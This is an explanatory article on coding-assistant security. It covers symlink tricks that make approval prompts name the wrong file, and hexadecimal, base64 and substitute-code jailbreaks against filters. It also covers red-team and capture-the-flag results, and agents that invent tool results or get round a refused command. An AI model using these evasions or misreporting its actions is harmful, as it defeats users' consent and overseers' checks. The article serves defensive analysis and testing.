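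Anthropic closed Tego's report as "Informative", meaning it did not consider the finding a vulnerability. It reasoned that a user who trusts a folder already gives the project broad rights to read, edit and run things. Tego agrees that Anthropic applied its rule consistently but thinks the rule relies too heavily on one click.

In the documentation of late October 2026, an import is external when its path "resolves outside your working directory", and rule files that are links need the same approval. Anthropic may therefore have closed the gap, but the documentation does not mention Tego's report, and nobody appears to have published a retest.

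### Approving one file and changing another

Wiz's *GhostApproval*, a report of 8 July 2026, describes a similar problem with edits in six assistants. Wiz sells cloud security products, including one that detects this attack. The test repository contained a link that looked like a project settings file but led to a sensitive file in the user's home folder, such as the list of keys that can be used to log in to the computer or a file of commands that run whenever the user opens a terminal. The README contained instructions to change the "settings", and the user only had to tell the assistant to follow the README.

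Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity showed the user the proposed edit, but under the link's name. In one of the Claude Code tests, the model's reasoning identified the file as "actually a zsh configuration file", a file of terminal commands. The edit prompt still identified it only as project_settings.json.

The Hacker News explains that these assistants' approval prompts show the path the assistant was given, not the path where the write will land. Even if the model has detected a symbolic link, the prompt doesn't tell the user. The harness can look up the real file before it shows the prompt, without relying on the model to detect the link.

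Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf changed the file first and then offered to reverse the change. Augment did not ask at all. It also read a file of fake cloud access keys through a link and displayed the keys in the chat.

| Assistant | What the user saw | Maker's response | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button after the write | Accepted | 27 May, in language server 1.69.0 |
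| Google Antigravity | A prompt naming the link | Accepted | 22 May |
| Cursor | A proposed edit under the link's name | Accepted | Version 3.0 |
| Claude Code | A prompt naming the link | Rejected | Now warns about links; start date disputed |
| Augment | No prompt | Acknowledged | None announced |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons after the write | Acknowledged | None announced |

Amazon's fix is in the language server, a background program that its editor plug-ins share. The server normally updates itself, but some company networks block the update. Users on those networks need a newer plug-in, because the AWS security bulletin, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), offers no workaround.

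MITRE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026) describes a more specific mistake in Cursor. Before writing, Cursor worked out where the path really led, but if that step failed, it wrote to the original path without asking. An attacker who could make the step fail could get past the check. This differs slightly from what Wiz saw, since the user in its test clicked "Accept". The record may combine two findings, because Cursor's advisory also credits Cato AI Labs, another research team.

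In May, the security company Adversa AI had published much the same attack against six assistants, including GitHub Copilot and Grok Build, which Wiz did not test. The Hacker News reasonably concludes that the makers share a design weakness. Neither it nor ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* found any sign that criminals had used GhostApproval before Wiz published it.

### Have Augment and Windsurf shipped a fix?

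Augment received Wiz's first report on 12 February and promised an update, but it does not appear to have announced a fix. Windsurf's maker, Cognition, received its report on 2 March but did not confirm receipt until 23 June. By then, Amazon and Google had released their fixes.

Cognition's editor now seems to be called Devin Desktop, which still reads some settings from a "legacy Windsurf directory". Devin (2026) lists changes to the program's pre-release versions, and no entry from mid-September to early December mentions symbolic links or GhostApproval. The list sometimes includes security fixes, such as one in September with its official number, but Cognition could have fixed this flaw earlier in the summer, or without saying so.

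Some of the listed changes affect approval. Since 17 October, the program has applied the assistant's edits directly to files by default, and users who want the old review display have to turn it back on. On 28 October, Cognition fixed a bug that sometimes hid the "Allow" and "Reject" buttons for certain requests, including edits to several files at once. The 2 December version can ask users before adding a folder from outside the workspace to a session. None of these entries covers what happens when a file inside the workspace is a link to one outside it. Until Cognition or an independent tester explains this, it would be sensible to keep both Windsurf and Augment away from strangers' repositories, as The Hacker News advised in July.

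### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic told Wiz that the attack was outside its threat model, the set of attacks its product should withstand. Anthropic considered the result the user's responsibility because the user had to confirm trust in the folder before the session began and then confirmed the edit.

The best argument for this position is that a trusted project can usually run code. If a developer asks an assistant to run a hostile project's tests, the attacker can put the attack in the tests and doesn't need a link. By trusting the project, the user has then already exposed the computer, and a better edit prompt would protect very little.

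Other makers have reasoned similarly. In 2025, the security vendor Tenable reported in *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* that file names could inject instructions into Windsurf's prompt. According to Tenable, Windsurf's maker believed that the folder-trust question in VS Code, the editor Windsurf is built on, partly reduced the risk.

But the argument is much weaker if the tests run in a sandbox. *Breaking the Workspace Boundary*, from another security vendor, CodeAnt AI, explains that Claude Code's sandbox restricts shell commands and the programs they start, while a separate permission system controls the built-in editing tool. Users can have Claude Code accept edits automatically, but only in the working folder and any folders they have added. Claude Code is therefore meant to protect outside files even after the user has trusted the project. A link that misdirects the editing tool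 lets a hostile project change files that its sandboxed tests could not reach.

Anthropic has accepted some reports about links in folders that the user had presumably trusted. It repaired the deny rules. Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code* describes another case, in which a sandboxed program could create a link and Claude Code would then write through it from outside the sandbox. In those cases, Claude Code broke a limit that the user or the sandbox had set, whereas in the GhostApproval test the user had approved a prompt. The distinction is coherent, though Anthropic has not explained it in these terms.

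Amazon's bulletin also covers CVE-2026-12957, a flaw that let a hostile project run commands through its configuration files. Amazon says the user first had to trust the workspace, the same condition Anthropic relies on, but Amazon still treated the flaw as a vulnerability and fixed it. According to SecurityWeek, the commands could have captured the developer's cloud credentials.

### Consent to a file the user never saw

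Wiz replies that consent requires accurate information. If the approval prompt names a settings file but the edit changes the list of login keys, the user has not meaningfully agreed to that edit. Wiz does not claim to settle how far a tool should protect people from deceptive projects, but it notes that Amazon, Google and Cursor all treated the problem as theirs to fix.

Wiz has the better argument about the edit prompt. A user who approves a suspicious change to a correctly named file has made a bad decision and shares the blame for it. With GhostApproval, the user approved a change to a different file from the one that was edited. They could have found the link by inspecting the folder by hand, but the prompt is meant to make that unnecessary.

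Parts of Anthropic's own product support this view. According to the documentation, the import dialog exists "to protect you from files other people commit to a shared project". If trusting the folder settled everything, the dialog would have no purpose. Anthropic (2026) also records that, since a change on 30 October, users can no longer approve an action from the list of recently blocked actions unless they can read it in full, even if the only obstacle is a short terminal window.

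The part of Anthropic's argument that relies on user approval may also apply less often now. *Auto mode becomes Claude Code's default* (2026), in the newsletter This week in Claude, reported in August that on most paid plans Claude Code had stopped asking about each command and flagged only dangerous ones. If users approve fewer actions, their responsibility depends more on their decision to trust the folder.

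### A developer who only wants to look

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an unfamiliar library is safe to use. They copy the repository and start a coding assistant to ask what the code does. The assistant first prompts them to say whether they trust the folder, but they can't know yet because they opened it to find out.

GhostApproval is not very likely to succeed here. The developer asked for an explanation, so a request to edit a settings file would be out of place, and they could decline it. They would not have that chance if the assistant wrote to the file before asking or never asked.

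The import attack is harder to avoid because the file leaves the computer before the developer types a question. The developer can stop it only when asked whether to trust the folder. Tego notes that a project can inherit trust from the folder above it, so some developers won't be asked. Someone who has trusted the folder where they keep all their copied repositories has, in effect, trusted every repository they copy there later.

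The publisher's reputation is not a reliable guide either. The Hacker News reported that in June a worm called Miasma planted configuration files for AI assistants in a Microsoft Azure repository. Its code ran as soon as a developer opened the project in one of several assistants. In response, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories, any of which a developer could reasonably have trusted.

Anthropic could reasonably advise people to inspect an unknown repository before they open it with an assistant. Tego's link was easy to find, because GitHub marks symbolic links and shows where they lead. But reading unfamiliar code is one of the things people want an assistant for. Besides the choice to trust the folder or leave it, it would help to offer them a session that can read the project but does not load its settings, follow links out of it or change anything.

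### A build machine with nobody at the keyboard

Many companies have machines that automatically copy and test a project whenever someone proposes a change. Some now also run a coding assistant on them, for example to review the change. Nobody is present to answer a question, so any consent has to come from the operator who set up the job, perhaps a year earlier.

The operator knew the project when deciding to trust the repository, but not the changes that people would propose later. If outsiders can propose changes, they can add a link or edit the instruction file long after that decision. Tego considers build machines a realistic target because they often come from standard templates, so the locations of sensitive files are easy to guess.

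If the job runs the project's tests without a sandbox, an outsider's code can already read whatever the job can read, and the operator should keep passwords and keys off that machine with or without an assistant. Anthropic's position is fair in that case. But if the job only asks the assistant to comment on the change, the operator can reasonably expect that nothing in the change will run. An import that fetches another file from the machine breaks that expectation, and the operator never got a prompt that could have revealed the import.

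*This week in Claude* mentions research from the Black Hat security conference in August, which showed that text in a GitHub issue, a public message to a project's developers, could make an automated job leak its Claude Code access key.

Anthropic has since added some controls that work without a person present. Since 22 October, one of Claude Code's review commands has required trust in the workspace. If there is no terminal in which to prompt for it, the command won't run unless the script that started it states that the workspace is trusted. An optional setting from 30 October blocks the editing tools from any path outside the working folders, and another from 6 November denies actions that would otherwise wait for an answer. These settings make responsibility clearer, since an operator who writes "trusted" into a script has made a deliberate choice. That choice still makes sense only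 for projects whose changes the operator controls.

### When did Claude Code start to warn about links?

Wiz sent its report to Anthropic on 14 February 2026 and lists version 2.1.42 of Claude Code as affected. On 7 July, the day before publication, Anthropic told Wiz that the edit prompt had included a warning about links since version 2.1.32, which it dated to 5 February. Anthropic said the warning came from an internal review.

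These statements are hard to reconcile, because 2.1.42 is the later version and should already have had the warning. Wiz's screenshots show a prompt without one, though Wiz agrees that versions from 2.1.173 onwards warn the user. ITPro instead dates the warning to around the time Wiz revealed its findings.

Both companies could be right if the early warning did not cover the kind of link or file that Wiz used. Wiz might also have made its screenshots with an older version than the one it listed. Anthropic was working on links at about that time, since MITRE's record of the second deny-rule flaw appeared on 6 February. Anyone with versions 2.1.32 and 2.1.42 could settle the question by running both on the same test repository, but neither company has published such a test.

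Whether Anthropic's date is correct affects who deserves credit for the warning more than who was right about consent. If it is correct, the company had decided before anyone reported the problem that users should know about the link. Anthropic can still call the warning extra protection that it never promised in its threat model.

### Show the real file, then wait

The companies agree more about what an approval prompt should do than about who is to blame for a bad one. Wiz recommends that an assistant check where a path actually leads before showing the prompt, warn clearly if the file is outside the workspace, and write nothing until the user agrees. Claude Code's warning already does much of this, although Anthropic rejected the report.

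Claude Code's editing tools no longer write through symbolic links. The model has to request the edit again under the real file's name, so the approval prompt shows that name. This causes little disruption. Some projects make CLAUDE.md a link to an instruction file that other assistants also use, and the model then edits that file directly.

The harness needs to ask before it writes an edit, because an undo button can restore only the file. If the edit added a login key or a command, someone may have used it before the user clicks "Reject". The harness also needs to ask before it reads a private file, since nobody can take the file back after the harness has sent it to a model.

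A warning about files outside the workspace should also look different from an ordinary edit prompt. Edits outside the workspace should be rare enough that a separate warning can still get the attention of someone who has been approving edits all afternoon.

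## Why do such tricks often fail against layered defences?

A disguised request usually has to get past several checks, and a disguise that defeats one of them may make no difference to the next. Suppose a user asks a coding assistant, in base64, to open a private file outside the workspace. An input filter that only searches for forbidden words will let the request through. The model then has to decode it correctly, and may refuse it as it would the plain version.

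If the model makes a tool call, the disguise no longer helps, because the harness checks the path in the call, not the user's wording. If the model leaves the path in base64, the harness looks in the workspace for a file with a meaningless name and almost certainly finds none. A shell command could still hide the path from the harness, in which case the sandbox would have to block access to the file.

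If a faulty path check lets the assistant read the file, a filter on the answer could still stop it from displaying a password. By then, however, the harness has already sent the file to the company that runs the model.

With other requests, such as those for instructions for making a weapon, the answer itself is harmful. Path checks and sandboxes do not help because the assistant can answer without opening a file, so the system depends on the model and its filters. Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of filters for such requests.

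### Two filters around one model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's filters. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model used the list to write sample questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers added translations, paraphrases and known disguises, then trained two filters on the results.

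The input classifier checks the request. After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer, so the user sees only the beginning.

The researchers compare their layers to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so an attack that gets through one layer may be stopped by another. In an automated test with attacks kept out of the training data, the protected model refused more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers also made the system refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests and use 23.7% more computation.

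The team also invited 405 people to attack an earlier, stricter prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a subject. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten target questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

One report's apparent success was due to a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Windsurf's ignored deny list was a similar failure, in which one part of the program didn't enforce a correct rule held in another.

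### What the two filters missed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses exposed by further testing. In one kind of attack, the user scatters pieces of a request through a longer, harmless text and has the model put them back together, so the input classifier finds nothing forbidden in any single place. In the other, the user gets the model to answer in substitute words. The answer looks harmless to a filter that can't see the request, because the request contains the key to the substitutions. A filter has less need of the request when the answer is in base64, which it may be able to decode without a key.

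Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which first checks the request alone, then checks the request and answer together at short intervals as the answer grows. A scattered request often becomes recognisable when the model starts to reassemble it, and substitute words are easier to spot next to the instructions that introduced them. The researchers gave their existing type of input classifier the whole exchange as input, and did not need a special training method.

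### Do the red-team results show an improvement?

To compare the systems, Anthropic again paid outsiders to attack them, which is called red-teaming. The attackers needed one method that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues count a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

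| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

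The exchange classifier's vulnerability rate was less than half the older system's, but it is based on only two vulnerabilities. At the older rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four, and chance alone would give two or fewer roughly one time in five. The three newer systems together provide stronger evidence, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. This comparison is still rough, because the team changed the rewards and replaced half the questions before testing the last two systems.

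Attackers also needed more time to beat the exchange classifier. Four methods got the older system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail, and their inventors reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Only one method did this against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

### A cheap check before a costly one

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the two separate filters because a fairly large model had to read every answer as well as every request. The researchers reduced this with a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better one. A false alarm at the first stage only leads to a second check, so the first stage can flag a lot of harmless text without inconveniencing users. About 10% of the traffic went on to the second stage. Compute use fell by a factor of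 5.4, although newer, more efficient software for the second stage accounted for a factor of three.

In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, which is much simpler than a language model. While a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which represent the text so far. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight it has learned and adds up the results:

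probability of harm = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here the a's are the activations, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about eight billion.

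A single odd token could set off a false alarm, so the researchers trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens. In use, it keeps a running average. If this passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of the traffic, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These are the scores before σ converts them into probabilities, so a positive score means that harm is more likely than not. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or a probability of about 44%. With a threshold of 50%, the answer would continue, even though the probe's score alone indicated harm.

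A cascade saves money because its second stage examines only the exchanges that the first stage flags, but this means that any attack the first stage misses gets through. If the first stage misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 10% of those it receives, the cascade stops 0.98 × 0.90 = 88.2% of attacks and misses 11.8%, more than the second stage would miss by itself. The first stage therefore has to flag exchanges even on weak suspicion.

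Anthropic's cascade did better than that example because it used the probe's score again in the final decision. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than the classifier alone. Their mistakes also overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, presumably because the probe works from the protected model's activations, while a separate classifier has to interpret the text itself.

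### One refusal in 2,000

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. They found no method that got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

In a trial throughout December 2025, Anthropic also ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of those may have been real attacks, so the false positive rate could be lower. At 0.05%, a task with 100 independent checks would have about a 5% chance of a false alarm, compared with 33% at the 0.4% rate estimated for the best characters-per-token filter.

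Cunningham and colleagues contrast this 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported a year earlier, which probably overstates the improvement. When Cunningham's team rebuilt the older design for its own comparison, the rebuilt version refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and the plain exchange classifier refused less than the final system does. The drop in computation is much more impressive, and it matters for safety because a company is more likely to run a filter on everything if the filter needs little computation.

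These results don't transfer directly to coding assistants. The red-teamers asked about weapons, and the classifiers were trained to recognise answers to such questions. A company could write a constitution for harmful code, but the boundary would be harder to draw because fixing a flaw and exploiting it involve much of the same text. The false positive rate on programmers' files might also be quite different.

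Attackers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade in 569,000 queries, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty attackers' failure to find one for the final system is encouraging, but it is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

### What disguise costs the attacker

A request can get past every filter and still produce a poor answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally. Its score fell to 32.3% and 49% under two attack methods that split up the question and disguised the answer.

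Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first method had left the model scoring only slightly above that. An attacker who needs expert help and can't tell a good answer from a bad one would gain very little from the model.

Encoding probably reduces a model's performance most in long, exact work, such as writing a program in disguised form, where one wrong character may break it. A file name is much shorter, and once the model has decoded it correctly, the tool call and everything that follows are in plain text, so the model can work as well as ever. Designers should therefore not count on this loss of performance to protect files.

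The difference between 32.3% and 49% also shows that some disguises impair the model much less than others, and the researchers expect attackers to find ones that impair it less. Newer models may also handle the same disguises better than Claude Opus 4 did.

### Three layers with the same blind spot

If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of attacks will get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But the mistakes are independent only if an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

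Now suppose that 5% of attacks use a disguise that none of the layers can read. Each layer still misses 10% overall, but half its misses are the same as everybody else's. For n layers that each miss a share m of attacks, including a shared blind spot s:

share missed by all = s + (1 − s) × ((m − s) ÷ (1 − s))ⁿ

| Number of layers | Missed by all if independent | Missed by all with a shared 5% blind spot |
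|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

With the blind spot, about 501 of the 10,000 attacks get past three layers, fifty times as many as before. The fourth layer stops practically none of these. Replacing one of the existing layers with a different kind of check would work better.

Filters are likely to share blind spots when a company builds them from the same small model or trains them on the same examples. A path check is unlikely to share those blind spots, because it resolves a path and does not interpret language. It may have its own bugs, but a private code that confuses a trained filter will not normally trigger them.

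In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) tested how much using different models together helps when language models judge other models' answers and attacks try to change their verdicts. The best attack succeeded 73.8% of the time against one small Gemma model, 39.4% against a panel of three different models that decided by majority vote, and 19.3% against a panel of seven. In preliminary experiments, panels of models from a single family gave a much smaller improvement.

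Using different kinds of filters helps little if each one is weak. With one of three common filters, the attack still succeeded between 58.4% and 67.5% of the time. All three together reduced this to 42.1%. If the 73.8% rate is the right starting point for these filters too, independent filters would have reduced it to about 46%. The measured figure has a margin of error of nearly seven points, so the filters may well have failed independently, but each stopped few attacks on its own.

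### The contest in which every defence failed

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that tested layered defences against determined opponents. The organisers hid a six-character secret in the prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, both now several generations old. Some teams tried to protect the secret, and other teams (or sometimes the same ones) tried to extract it.

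A defence could have three layers: instructions to the model, an ordinary program that altered its answer, and a language model that could alter the answer again. The defended model also had to remain useful for other tasks, so it could not refuse everything. Of 72 defences, 44 passed this test. Only 4% of the attackers' 137,063 chats with these defences succeeded, but each defence failed at least once.

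Most attempts failed, but every defence could still be broken. A curious person who tries one trick once will usually fail, but these attackers could practise on each defence before their scored attempts, and the defence stayed the same. They were also patient, and about 15% of successful chats contained at least four attacker messages, compared with 6% of unsuccessful ones.

The layers had much in common. Both filters had to recognise the secret in the model's answer, and different teams often had similar ideas about how. One winning defence removed the secret in base64, base32 and hexadecimal as well as in plain characters. But the model could express the secret in many other ways, and one winning team had the model use an invented code.

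Some filters helped the attackers. The defended system could respond differently if its answer contained the real secret, so a team could confirm a guess without using up a scored attempt. A filter that gives detailed reasons for each refusal could create the same problem in a commercial product.

Maloyan, who won a prize as an attacker in the contest, sorts the successful methods into four groups. Three changed the form of the text, by presenting it as program code, replacing characters with numbers, or splitting words. According to the thesis, normalising the text before filtering would neutralise all three. The defender would convert code formatting to a standard form, decode the numbers and rejoin the words. The filter would then be much more likely to recognise what the attacker was asking for or what the model was about to reveal.

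The fourth group made the request look like part of a legitimate task, such as testing. Normalisation doesn't help here, because the text is already in plain language. The thesis recommends strictly separating the developer's instructions from the user's text, which is sensible but hard to guarantee in a model that receives both through the same channel.

Normalisation would probably have stopped many of the attacks people used, but the defences might still have failed, since attackers could have switched to another private code or to plain language. In a separate experiment on the contest data, Maloyan found that the three layers reduced the success rate from about 90% to between 15% and 25%. That is a large improvement against a single attempt, but it offers much less protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

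The contest rules also prevented the best defence, which is to keep the secret from the model. The secret had to be in the prompt, so the model could always reveal it. A coding assistant does not need most of the private files on a computer. If the harness never reads them, no wording can make the model reveal their contents.

### How well do current models resist prompt injection?

The models in the contest are a poor guide to those of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in the company's own automated tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages describe attacks in a test environment, not the probability of a real breach.

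Gray Swan, a security firm, ran a harder outside test with 1,810 selected attacks on coding, computer use and other tool use. It counted a scenario as a success for the attacker if any of 15 attempts worked. The estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra with its safeguards on, and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan test, also after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The two tests may not have used the same attacks, so the figures are not enough to conclude that Opus 5 is safer than Astra.

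Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the last figure would be about 99%, so some scenarios evidently resisted repeated attacks while others were weak. Repetition helps an attacker less when attempts fail for the same reason, and extra layers likewise add less protection when they share a weakness.

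Results also depend on what the assistant is doing. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards. If the attempts were independent, this result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, an attack succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. The safeguards therefore stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

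Anthropic's Boris Cherny makes a stronger claim for Claude Code with Opus 5. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes him as saying that the success rate drops to "~0" when the model's training is combined with injection probes and auto mode. This combination is close to what the independence argument recommends, because a probe and a permission system fail in different ways. But the claim comes from the developer, and a rounded zero is hard to evaluate without knowing how many attacks were tried and how strong they were.

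A layer also has to hold when the model itself tries to get around it. In Codex's Auto-review, a second model examines certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and blocks those it considers unsafe. OpenAI tested how the first model responds to a refusal. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by requesting much the same command again. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured review. Astra made no such attempt, but OpenAI cautions that this does not prove it will respect every restriction elsewhere.

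## What can a tester conclude from a refusal, an answer or an apparent file?

A coding assistant's reply is weak evidence of what the assistant did, because the model writes most of the reply and can describe a file it never opened in much the same words as one it read. In an authorised test, a company's testers can get better evidence from the harness, which can record every tool call.

| Outcome | Explanations that fit | Evidence that would separate them |
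|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A filter stopped the request; the model declined; the harness or sandbox blocked a tool call; something broke down | Filter verdicts, tool-call records and errors in the log |
| Decoding, then refusal | The model read the request and declined it; it misread the request and declined that; an output filter cut the answer short | The decoded text next to the original; filter verdicts |
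| Compliance | The safeguards failed; the request was allowed anyway; the model only claims to have acted | The same request in plain words; tool-call records; the state of the disk |
| Text that looks like a system file | A protected file; a harmless file from a sandbox; an example from the project; an invention | A tool-call record with the full path; a planted test file |

### Turn the log on first

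Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains how to export Claude Code's activity log. According to Niemi, writing for Elastic, which sells log storage and search software, the log shows which tools ran, whether they succeeded, and whether the user or an automatic rule approved them. The export is off by default, and it omits prompts and tool arguments unless someone enables them separately. Without those details, the log may show that Claude Code read a file but not which one. OpenAI's Codex CLI also logs tool decisions, according to the independent blog post *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026).

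### Refusals

If the log contains no tool call, a filter or the model stopped the request before the harness's path check ran, so the refusal is not evidence that the check works. If the log contains a call that the harness blocked, the path check worked, at least for that path.

Some refusals happen because a safety check did not work. Anthropic explains that Cowork, its agent for office work, denies a call if the safety check could not run or finish, and the log marks the check as "unavailable". A tester without the log might count this refusal as a correct decision about the request.

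The model's own explanation may also be false, and an invented reason looks just like a real one. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, 688 questions that it could answer only with a tool, and made every tool call fail. The model rarely invented a reason for refusing. Under a neutral prompt, it did so in about 1.7% of its replies, for example by saying it had no access to account balances when the tool offered exactly that. Under a prompt that told it to rely on the tool's result, it did so in only one reply.

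If the model decodes a request and then declines it, the tester learns that the encoding got past any input filter and that the model could read it. The tester should still compare the decoded text with the original, in case the model misread it and refused a different request. If the assistant refuses without decoding anything, the tester can send a harmless sentence in the same encoding as a control. An assistant that refuses this too is probably reacting to the encoding, and in a programmer's tool that refusal is a false positive worth reporting.

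### Compliance

If an assistant answers a disguised request, the tester can credit the disguise only if the assistant refuses the same request in plain words. The answer may also describe something that never happened. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Depending on the model, the agents reported a tool's result without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs.

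The harness was partly responsible. In 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs in which no tool ran, the model had written a tool call and a final answer together, and the harness accepted the answer and ended the run without carrying out the call. Most of the models were old. A better harness can help a lot, as one of these models made tool calls in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% through its own built-in format for tool calls.

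People who judge only an agent's answers can easily miss that it made up a result. Gurram compared an automatic check of the tool records with the verdicts of three annotators, who had only a description of each task to judge against. The check and the annotators disagreed on 18 of 85 runs, and in eight of those the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

### Why a plausible password file proves nothing

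An assistant can invent a password file, just as a chat model without tools can. On Linux, parts of the invented file may match the real one, because the system creates the first accounts, which are nearly the same on most computers.

Some researchers use this ability deliberately. *LLMHoney* (2025) describes a honeypot, a decoy server for studying attackers, in which a language model writes the replies. It suggests the model could also invent the contents of any unknown file an intruder opens. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such decoys, finds that models can write varied, believable content but cannot create a real file or run a real program.

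Models also invent answers after a failed read. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four agents on a real file system with deliberate faults. When the operating system denied access to a file, 78.1% of runs ended with an honest report or no answer, but 15.3% ended with a confident wrong answer. When a tool returned only part of the data, confident wrong answers rose to 38.3%. The tasks involved finding facts in data files, so the rate for invented password files could be quite different.

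A short calculation shows how little the text is worth:

odds after seeing the text = odds before × (chance of the text if the file was read ÷ chance of the text if it was not)

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 1% chance that the assistant read the file. Suppose also that the text would always appear if it did, and would appear in one run in five if it didn't. Seeing the text raises the odds from 1:99 to 5:99, so the chance that the assistant read the file is still about 5%.

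Even real file contents can come from the wrong computer. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt (2025) describes an AI testing agent that seemed to have broken into a server but had read its own password file because of a mistake with quotation marks. Dolan-Gavitt works for XBOW, which sells automated security testing. Similarly, a coding assistant in a container can display the container's password file, which it may be allowed to read.

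### Planting a test file

The tester can avoid most of these problems by putting a long random value in a file the assistant should not be able to reach. One common type of random identifier has 122 random bits, so the chance of guessing it is about 1 in 5 × 10³⁶. If the value appears in a reply, the assistant almost certainly did not make it up.

XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens* gives advice on planting such files, which adapts easily to coding assistants:

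1. Generate a new value for each test, and remove the file afterwards.
2. Put the file outside the workspace, but make it readable for the account that runs the assistant. Otherwise the operating system may block the read, and the test will not show whether the harness would have done so.
3. Check that the file is in place before starting.
4. Keep the value out of the project, the prompts, the logs and any error messages. XBOW's test coordinator receives only the file's location and a hash of the value, which lets it confirm a match but does not reveal the value.

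The tester still needs the log, because a value that appears in a reply may have leaked through a command history or a copy of the test plan. If the value doesn't appear, the assistant may have read the file without quoting it, or an output filter may have removed the value.

A successful read can be intended behavior rather than a flaw. Dolan-Gavitt points out that the software on many home storage devices deliberately lets users read any file. Someone may likewise have given a coding assistant access to the test file's folder, so the tester should check the permission settings before reporting a flaw.

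### The hexadecimal trick of October 2024

In October 2024, Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's bug bounty programme 0DIN, disclosed that instructions encoded in hexadecimal could get ChatGPT-4o to write attack code that it refused to write when asked plainly. SecurityWeek, which reported the disclosure in *ChatGPT Jailbreak*, could not reproduce the trick and took this as a sign that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

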